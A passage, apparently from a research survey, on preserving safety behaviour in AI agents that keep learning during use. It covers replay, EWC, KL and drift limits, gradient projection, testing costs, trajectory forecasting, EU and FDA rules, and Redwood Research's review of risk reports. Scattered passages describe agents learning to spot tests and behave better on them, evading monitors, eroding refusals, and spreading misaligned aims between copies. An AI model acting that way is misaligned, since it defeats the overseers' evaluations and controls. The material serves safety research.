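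The safety tests contained requests that were not in the stored set, so the protection extended to new requests of a similar kind. It may not extend to different kinds of work. The constitution questions that Khursheed and colleagues mixed into training did not reduce cheating on code. In the office, examples stored in January would include no contractors or clients' software agents. Replay also can't fix how much an agent values a rule if every stored example shows a shortcut that looks unlikely to work.

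Alssum and colleagues tested one fine-tuning run after the safety training. DER keeps the original scores, so its target would not drift over many updates, but the experiment doesn't show whether 50 or 250 examples would still be enough after hundreds of updates.

### Penalising movement in weights or outputs

Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) stores no old examples during the new training. It adds a penalty for moving each weight θᵢ away from its value θᵢ* in the safe model:

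loss on the new task + Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the old behaviour is to weight i, so EWC penalizes changes to important weights more heavily. Its weakness is that it treats each weight separately. In the two-weight office model, the score for questioning a supplier's file request was w₁ + w₂. Lowering both weights by 0.05 reduces that score by 0.1, while lowering w₁ and raising w₂ by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The EWC penalty is the same in both cases. This may help explain why EWC protected refusals so unevenly while cutting the model's success on code from 20.7 to 8.5 percent.

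A developer can penalise changes in outputs instead. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two models give the same output probabilities and grows as the probabilities become more different. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. In two models with 3 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics or code moved the scores by 4.68 percentage points on average. The strongest KL penalty they tried reduced this to 2.29 points.

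The penalty pulls the model back towards its old behaviour whether a change was good or bad. This matters because, across the four models that Elcock and colleagues fine-tuned without a penalty, scores improved about as often as they got worse. Reinforcement learning with checked answers moved the scores by 1.53 points, compared with 4.96 for ordinary fine-tuning.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) suggest that this difference arises because many policies can solve a new task, and reinforcement learning on on-policy data tends to find one close to the original model. They found that forgetting depends on the KL distance from that model, measured on the new task. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), distance accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in their experiments. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation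 of only 0.52 across its own models and datasets, so distance accounted for about 27 percent of the variation there. A large KL distance is therefore a reason to retest a model, but a small one is weak evidence that a particular safeguard has survived.

### Removing the part of a gradient that conflicts with safety

Gradient projection changes the direction of a training step. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the new task and a the gradient of the loss on a set of safety examples. If g · a is negative, a step that helps the task would harm safety. The method then replaces g with

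g′ = g − (g · a / ‖a‖²) · a

which removes the conflicting part, so that a small step no longer changes the safety loss.

In the office model, reducing questions about colleagues' file requests gives g = (1, 0), and keeping questions about suppliers' file requests gives a = (−1, −1). Their dot product is −1, so the method replaces g with (0.5, −0.5). A step of size 0.1 then lowers w₁ by 0.05 and raises w₂ by 0.05. The score for a colleague's file request falls by 0.05, half as much as without the projection, and the score for a supplier's file request, the protected example, stays the same. But the score for a supplier's meeting request rises by 0.05, because that request was not in the protected set.

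In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) built this rule into a method called SafeGrad. SafeGrad also trains the model at each step to match the original model's outputs on safety examples, so it combines projection with replay. They tested it with only 100 safety examples, fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B on film reviews with between 5 and 25 percent harmful examples mixed in. Ordinary fine-tuning produced harmful replies to 35 to 54 percent of test prompts, while SafeGrad kept the rate between 3.3 and 4.4 percent. Average accuracy on the reviews was 93.7 percent with SafeGrad and 94.3 percent with ordinary fine-tuning.

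A-GEM uses the same projection as SafeGrad but without the extra safety training. In Alssum and colleagues' experiments, the rate of successful attacks on models trained with A-GEM rose to as much as 16.6 percent when the data were partly harmful. This suggests that projection provides only part of SafeGrad's protection, although SafeGrad was tested on different models and data.

It is less clear how much projection helps with ordinary data. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the two gradients, which is −1 for exactly opposite directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was −0.16 when all the training data were harmful and 0.02 when none were, so with harmless data there was, on average, no conflict for projection to remove. Yet Qi and colleagues found that training on harmless data weakened refusals, and *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that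 the two gradients are mostly opposed even for mathematics and code. An average near zero could hide conflicts in particular steps or parts of the network, but these results don't show whether it did.

Projection has an advantage over a black-box test because it uses the weights. In the fragile office assistant, the gradient for a supplier's request would show that a tiny weight update could stop the questions, but only if the developer had included such a request among the safety examples. The method also requires a lot of computation. According to *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026), computing reference gradients at every step often takes two to three times as much computation as normal training. The SafeGrad results, like DER's, come from single fine-tuning runs.

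### Choosing examples by gradient size

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested a longer sequence. They fine-tuned three models on general instructions, then mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Their method needs no safety examples. For each batch, it

1. computes the loss on every example and drops those more than one standard deviation from the average,
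2. computes the size of the gradient for each remaining example,
3. trains on the examples closest to the median size, which make up a fifth of the batch.

These are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the four stages:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
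| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA (separate weight directions for each task) | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Medium gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Random selection also helped, so some of the benefit may come from training on less data. The KL penalty barely reduced drift here, although it had halved drift in Elcock and colleagues' experiments. Differences in the penalty's strength or in the prompts it was applied to could explain the conflicting results.

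Large gradients came mainly from examples with very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens. The original models tend to write at length, so a one-word target requires a big correction. Bach and colleagues suggest that such corrections push the model back towards its state before safety training. They also tried gradient clipping, which keeps every example but shrinks the large gradients. On Qwen2.5-7B, clipping left the attack rate at 31.2 percent, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than the size of each step.

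Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was even safer, but it lowered task performance by one or two points. Gradient size doesn't indicate direction, so an example with a medium gradient can still conflict with a safeguard, and the method has no safety examples to detect this. It could also discard the lessons an assistant most needs. A manager's curt "No, ask me first" is a short answer to which the model had assigned a low probability, so it might produce the kind of gradient the method filters out.

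The selection requires 51 percent more computation. Four tasks in sequence test continual learning better than one, but Cursor's five-hour cycle could produce four updates in a day. The results also varied widely between stages. For Llama-3.1-8B with medium gradients, the standard deviation was 17.3 points around an average of 18.3, so the model was probably much less safe at some stages than the average in the table suggests.

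### A limit on each update or on the total

A developer can also set a maximum distance that the model may move, either in each update or in total from the version that passed the tests. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction.

If the KL distance between two models on a given prompt is D, a standard inequality shows that their probabilities of producing any particular kind of output differ by at most √(D/2). Limiting each update to D = 0.0002 therefore allows a forbidden answer to become at most one percentage point more likely per update. By a theorem in *MMLA* (2026), these allowances add up over a series of updates. After 100 updates, or 20 days at five updates a day, they total 100 percentage points, so the limit no longer guarantees anything. Real drift may be much smaller because some updates cancel out, but that is not guaranteed. If the total distance from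 the starting model is instead limited to D = 0.02, the forbidden answer can become at most ten percentage points more likely after any number of updates.

Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, use a limit of this second kind. They look for the change in weights Δ that most improves the new task while satisfying

½ · Δᵀ F Δ ≤ ρ

The left side approximates the average KL distance from the starting model on a set of reference prompts, and ρ is the budget. The matrix F accounts for how weights act together, which EWC's formula does not. For the supplier's file request, the left side is proportional to (Δ₁ + Δ₂)², so lowering one weight and raising the other by the same amount uses none of the budget. The method then selects training examples whose combined gradient comes closest to the ideal change. In four settings, including code and medical questions, Jung and colleagues report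 competitive task performance with less drift on the reference behaviour. They too fine-tuned each starting model once.

Their budget applies to an average over prompts, which can hide large changes on a few of them. A budget of 0.02 would allow a bad answer to go from 1 to 90 percent likely on eight prompts in every thousand, if nothing changed on the rest. The budget also covers only prompts like those in the reference set. *MMLA* similarly notes that, for agents, a KL limit measured during updates doesn't automatically control unseen histories, tool calls or side effects in the world.

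For a system whose approval rests on one test, a total limit is the better choice because it keeps the model close to the tested version. But this conflicts with the case for continual learning, because once the model reaches the limit, it can hardly learn anything that changes its behaviour on the reference prompts, even if that behaviour has become wrong. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) points out that ideas of desirable behaviour change too, so a model tied to its earlier versions may keep following an outdated rule. The developer would then have to test a newer version and measure distance from it.

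Limiting how far an agent's weights can move does not prevent a new belief from changing its plan. If an assistant reads in a note that a shortcut works 95 percent of the time, it may stop asking for permission even though its weights have not changed.

### Lessons stored as text

The other design choice is to keep the weights frozen and let the agent learn only through notes. People can read the notes, delete them, restore yesterday's version, or test the effect of a single line by removing it.

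Readable notes can still have effects that a reader wouldn't predict, as the rule about approval limits did in SEABench. Shao and colleagues found that both notes and weight updates could weaken refusals, but they tested the two with different models and tasks, so their results don't show whether the same lesson is safer stored in notes or in weights.

Text also becomes harder to check as it accumulates. A person can review five new notes a day, but probably not 500, and a fault in a stored program can be harder to spot than one in a sentence. Before saving a proposed note, a developer could adapt replay by putting the note into the context window and rerunning a fixed set of safety examples. This requires no training, but it would miss a note that causes harm only in combination with later notes or in a situation the examples don't cover.

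Notes may also be a poor way to store some kinds of learning. Byrnes doubts that they can hold truly new concepts. Behdin and colleagues say it is an open question whether a limited context window gives an agent enough room to explore and work out which of its actions led to a reward. Text seems clearly better for names, preferences and office procedures, because the lesson fits in a sentence and its owner can correct it. A skill that takes thousands of attempts to learn may have to be stored in the weights, where the developer can limit the change but can't read it.

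## Testing and approving a system that keeps changing

Even when updates are limited, the results still need testing, and a system that keeps learning can produce many versions. A release every five hours, as in Cursor's loop, produces about 1,750 versions a year. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company with its own model, which learns about the business and updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 new versions a day (500 × 1,440).

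Chan considers current evaluation methods too expensive to run continually but doesn't estimate the cost. A rough calculation supports her view. Suppose a developer wants an 80 percent chance of noticing when an update raises the failure rate from 1 to 1.5 percent, and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The standard formula for comparing two rates gives about 6,100 test requests for each version. That comes to 10.7 million requests a year for the five-hour cycle and 4.4 billion a day for Chan's 500 companies. Even if no update was harmful, the five-hour cycle would produce about 88 false alarms a year, and the 500 companies would get 36,000 a day.

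Programs can send those requests, but some tests need people, such as tests of how much a model would help an expert develop a biological weapon. If such a test takes a week, a model that updates every five hours will be about 34 versions ahead of the one tested when the result arrives.

### Tests before release are no longer the last step

When developers test a model after its training has ended, their safety work comes after everything else that shapes the model, so they can find and correct problems that training introduced. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this a "last-mover advantage". Developers lose it if the model keeps learning in use, because that learning comes after the safety work.

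The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses some requests about security flaws. Users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. An assistant that learns from satisfied users could learn that an objection usually justifies a yes, and it would refuse fewer requests each month without anyone attacking it. It might also learn to recognise the formal style of test questions and answer them more carefully than questions from ordinary users.

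Other safeguards depend on the same order. Developers can remove dangerous material from a model's training data, but an agent that learns at work can find the material again. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can screen a whole dataset at once, but a malicious user could feed a learning agent one harmless-looking item at a time. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers calibrate a monitor on the version they release. As the system changes, the monitor may flag things the system has learned to do properly and miss new kinds of failure. If the agent can see its monitor scores and learns from them, the monitor in effect trains the agent to evade it.

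Before release, a developer could try to give the agent the kind of experience it will later accumulate, but this is difficult because months of real memory contain long chains of cause and effect. In the office, a note about contractors might exist because a supplier complained in March, a manager then made an exception, and the assistant applied it twice before someone narrowed it. A program can generate a memory file of the same size, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, following Alex Mallen, considers it much harder to generate one with such chains.

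Simulating the months directly is slow. If each of the assistant's 25,000 exchanges from January to June takes ten seconds, including a simulated reply, one history takes almost three days to run. A developer can run many histories at once, but the exchanges within each history must run in order because each one depends on those before it.

The essay describes two ways around this. Developers could audit real agents at intervals, which avoids the simulation but costs a lot. They could also test agents without any accumulated experience and hope that the results carry over. The essay expresses cautious optimism that this would be enough for agents that learn through text and can't change very far. For agents without such limits, companies might plausibly keep the learning system mostly in-house and release frozen snapshots as fast as they can test them, unless competitors or regulators push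 them to do otherwise, though the essay expresses uncertainty about how likely this is. Releasing only tested snapshots would restore the last step for customers, but not for the company's own staff, who would work with the version that is still learning.

### Mapping and forecasting paths

Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that testing a general-purpose agent after every change is infeasible. They propose instead to study the path its behaviour takes. An agent's full internal state has far too many dimensions for this, so they reduce it to a *behavioural profile*, made up of capabilities (what the agent can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). A very simple profile of the office assistant, with invented numbers, might look like this:

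| | January | April | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 70% | 80% | 88% |
| Asks before sending a file to an outsider | 95% | 90% | 60% |

The profile doesn't include particular facts the agent knows, such as a client's billing record, or the agent's tools and permissions. Two assistants with the same June profile could do very different amounts of damage if they know different facts or can reach different systems.

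In trajectory evaluation, testers first map which profiles an agent can reach and how likely each one is. After release, they forecast which profile a particular copy is moving toward. The map is more useful for addressing harm that arises from ordinary use, while the forecast is better for detecting an attacker who is steering the agent.

To draw the map, testers would build a sandbox, a controlled environment in which the agent works through many long histories. They can write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the agent, or let the agent choose what to do next. The agent receives feedback and learns by the same means as in real use. At regular intervals, the testers pause learning to measure the profile.

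These histories are the training data for the forecasts. Each example pairs the agent's state at one point and the inputs it received next with the profile the testers measured later. A monitor trained on these examples would estimate, for instance, the chance that by August this assistant will ask first less than half the time when it sends a file to an outsider. If the agent influences its own inputs, the monitor also has to predict that influence.

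Researchers have tried parts of this. Shao and colleagues' customer-service simulation was in effect a small sandbox, and it caught a sudden decline that an early test would have missed. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite only one precedent for forecasting, in which Bigelow and others (2025) predicted a language model's behaviour within a single session as evidence built up in its context window. Forecasting over months of notes or weight updates is still only a proposal.

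### Why some paths are hard to predict

A forecast works only if small differences between two agents stay small. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, they grow exponentially. Suppose two copies of an assistant differ by 0.001 on some measure and the difference doubles every week. After ten weeks it is about 1. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten weeks.

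Pacchiardi and colleagues think chaos is plausible in learning agents, and cite work that found it in very simple reinforcement learning systems coupled to their environment. But it isn't inevitable. If each update halves the difference between two copies, the copies become more alike and long forecasts are possible. Perdomo and colleagues' condition for stable retraining also makes each round bring two models closer together. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend designing update rules that do this where possible.

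The sandbox can also miss whole patterns of behaviour. A system may have several *attractors*, states it tends to settle into depending on where it starts. For example, an assistant whose patient manager praises its questions might write notes that favour asking, while one with an impatient manager might write notes that favour speed. Each note makes similar notes more likely, so the two assistants end up behaving very differently. A sandbox that simulates only patient managers would never show the second outcome.

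Testers need many simulated histories to find a rare outcome, even when the sandbox can produce it. If one history in 1,000 ends badly, a test of 100 histories will include no bad endings about 90 percent of the time. Testers need about 3,000 histories for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, and no number of good histories can prove that a bad ending is impossible. At the same rate, an assistant with a million users would have about 1,000 whose histories end badly.

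For this reason, Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest limiting how much experience an agent accumulates so that forecasts stay reliable, and pausing or reversing its learning when a monitor can no longer track it.

Pacchiardi and colleagues answer several objections. One is that no general-purpose learning agent can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. They reply, fairly, that only experiments can settle this, but they don't say what evaluators should do if the experiments confirm it. Another is that filters on an agent's outputs are enough. They reply that filters will still stop plainly harmful text but may miss newly learned behaviour or catch it too late. A third is that developers already explore possible behaviour by fine-tuning and attacking their models before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that this ignores what a particular agent experiences later. They accept a fourth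 objection, that users already build new agents faster than anyone can test them, but regard it as another reason to study how agents change.

### Testing fewer versions or fewer properties

Developers have less demanding options, though each has gaps. They can test every release if the tests are short. Cursor did this within its five-hour cycle, but its published account describes a check for significant regressions, not a full safety evaluation.

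A developer could instead thoroughly test a sample of releases, for example one a week. If an update introduces a fault that persists in later versions, the next weekly test has a good chance of finding it, although users may have been exposed to it for up to a week. If the next update removes the fault, the developer has only about a 3 percent chance of testing the version that had it. Updates often flip an agent's preferred action, so short-lived faults may be common. Researchers have sampled versions during training experiments, as Shao and colleagues did every ten steps, but for agents in use this too is mainly a proposal.

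*Metamorphic testing* reduces the number of properties instead. The tester chooses a change f to the input that should not affect the answer. If the system answers x with y, it should also answer f(x) with y. Chan's example is a self-driving car, which should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night. If the law changes in 2030, the right answers change, but the car should still obey the law in the same way by day and by night. The test therefore needs no up-to-date list of correct answers, which is useful when both the system and its surroundings keep changing.

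Consistent behaviour can still be wrong. A test might check that an outsider's first name doesn't affect whether the office assistant asks before sending them a file, but an assistant that has stopped asking altogether would pass. A developer would also need to add cases with fixed answers, such as a confidential file that must never leave the firm. Chan says that nobody has yet applied metamorphic testing to continual learning, and that it probably won't be enough by itself.

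The Oxford article proposes checking the network's internal features. If researchers knew, say, the 50 features that make a model refuse harmful requests, a program could check them after every batch of updates and might notice damage before the behaviour changed. But current methods for finding such features describe a fixed network. An update could move the refusal mechanism elsewhere, and the check would then raise a false alarm or, worse, monitor features that no longer control refusal.

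An agent that learns from everything it meets can also learn from frequent tests, and Chan warns that models may adapt to repeated evaluations. Testing a copy with learning switched off stops the agent from learning from the tests. However, a developer that releases only versions with good scores is still selecting for those scores, and over 1,750 rounds a year this could favour versions that do better on the test but no better elsewhere. Fresh test cases reduce the risk but make testing more expensive.

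### Legal rules for systems that learn after approval

The European Union's AI Act contains two rules written for *high-risk* systems that keep changing. High-risk systems include AI for recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, and AI in some products that already need outside safety checks, such as medical devices.

Paragraph 4 of *Article 15*, in the European Commission's edition, requires developers of systems that go on learning to do as much as they can to prevent possibly biased outputs from affecting the system's later input, and to take measures against any such feedback loops that remain. A hiring tool that learns only from the people it selected is a clear example. Because the rule is about biased outputs, it covers only part of endogenous shift. It is much less clear whether it covers an assistant whose short replies make clients write shorter messages.

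Under the other rule, a high-risk system has to pass a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements. After a *substantial modification*, it counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the initial assessment and either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The paper is from CERRE, a research centre whose project had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

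Taken literally, this could require a new assessment after many updates. Paragraph 4 of *Article 43*, also in the European Commission's edition, therefore makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider predetermined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the assessment must have covered these changes. The recital describes learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions and doesn't mention weights, so the exception could plausibly also cover learning through notes.

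Developers have more time to prepare than the original Act gave them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the Act so that its high-risk rules start on December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new dates cover the definition of high risk, the requirements (including Article 15) and the duties of providers. They don't cover the later part of the same chapter that contains Article 43, but that article has little practical effect until there are requirements to assess a system against.

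The amended Act also largely exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market before these dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.) A hiring tool released in 2027 might learn to behave very differently by 2029 without being redesigned, and the amendment doesn't specify whether learned changes count as design changes.

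The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea for medical devices, called a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes planned changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

Such plans deal with one system at a time. In an invented example from CERRE, a hospital has one program that estimates each patient's surgical risk and another that uses the estimate to set how sensitive its alarms are after the operation. The maker of the risk program recalibrates it on newer patients, as its approved plan allows, and it becomes more accurate. The alarms may now work less well, because their maker tested them with the old estimates. The combination is less safe even though neither program has undergone a substantial modification.

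### Whether anyone can declare a general agent's changes in advance

For a narrow device, a plan can be specific. The maker might promise to retrain a scan reader once a year on the same type of scan and to keep its accuracy above a stated level in every age group. Even then, deciding which changes the plan covers takes judgement. CERRE discusses a firm that routinely retrains a hiring tool on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift the tool's performance for different groups of applicants.

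A general agent often has no starting point for such a plan. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually lack an initial conformity assessment that defines their purpose, so there is nothing to compare a change with. Their use can also drift into a high-risk area. Suppose the personnel department notices that the office assistant summarises mail well, so staff there ask it to summarise applicants' CVs and later to compare applicants. The assistant's success has led to a use close to recruitment. CERRE finds it unclear whether uses like these would make the firm legally responsible as the provider of a high-risk system. The rule fits even less well if an agent takes up such work on its own, because it assumes that someone chose the new purpose.

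Behaviour is also hard to specify. In January, nobody could have listed what the assistant would learn about contractors or clients' software agents by June. A developer could declare limits on the changes instead of the changes themselves. For example, the assistant could be allowed to learn anything that keeps wrongly sent files below 1 percent on a given test, never lets it approve its own requests, and keeps it within a set distance of the tested version. CERRE reads Article 43 as requiring learned changes to stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, which gives this approach some support. Regulators would have to decide whether a list of limits is enough to make the changes "pre-determined", and the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

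CERRE points out that developers can choose strategically how widely to define the initial assessment, because a wide definition means fewer reassessments later. Approving a plan wide enough to cover everything a general agent might learn establishes very little. And because of the hair-trigger result, black-box tests can't confirm beforehand that the next update will stay within the plan's limits, so the developer has to measure again after the update.

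So an advance plan seems workable for an agent that does one job, such as sorting invoices. For a general agent, a developer can realistically declare limits on a few important behaviours and what happens if the agent exceeds them. The Oxford article proposes several parts of such a system, including a maximum drift that triggers a new evaluation, detailed logs of what the model learned, and ongoing certification in which regulators can watch the model's behaviour in real time. It says none of these is fully developed.

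### What developers' risk reports say about change in use

AI companies also publish their own risk assessments when they release models. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* reviewed how five companies address the possibility that a model with mostly good aims acquires dangerous ones during use. This might happen only rarely, for instance when a model is given an unusually ambitious task with real resources, so tests before release could easily miss it. The aims might then spread to other copies through shared code, memory files or text on the internet. As a case of a character trait spreading during use, Redwood Research cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

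Only Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos explicitly discussed such spread. Meta's report on Muse Spark assessed the overall risk of losing control of the model but left out spread during use. The reports on Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 contained no substantive analysis of losing control, though OpenAI's included more relevant evidence than the other two, for example about monitoring. All five companies have since released newer models, so their current reports may differ.

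Redwood Research largely agrees with Anthropic's analysis, which relies on Mythos being too poor at long-term, secret planning to spread bad aims without being noticed quickly. This argument weakens as models improve. Redwood also criticises Anthropic's report for leaving this danger out of its overall conclusions, which seem to assume that the motives the model has when first deployed will last.

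A company might argue instead that its earlier models never spread bad aims, so a slightly more capable one probably won't. Redwood Research considers this argument fairly reasonable if the new use resembles earlier ones, but weaker as capabilities grow. An agent with long-term aims might also wait until it has a good chance of success, so the lack of past incidents could partly reflect a lack of opportunity. Redwood Research asks Anthropic to treat the spread of bad aims between copies as a separate risk, and to assess how stable a model's motives are throughout its use.
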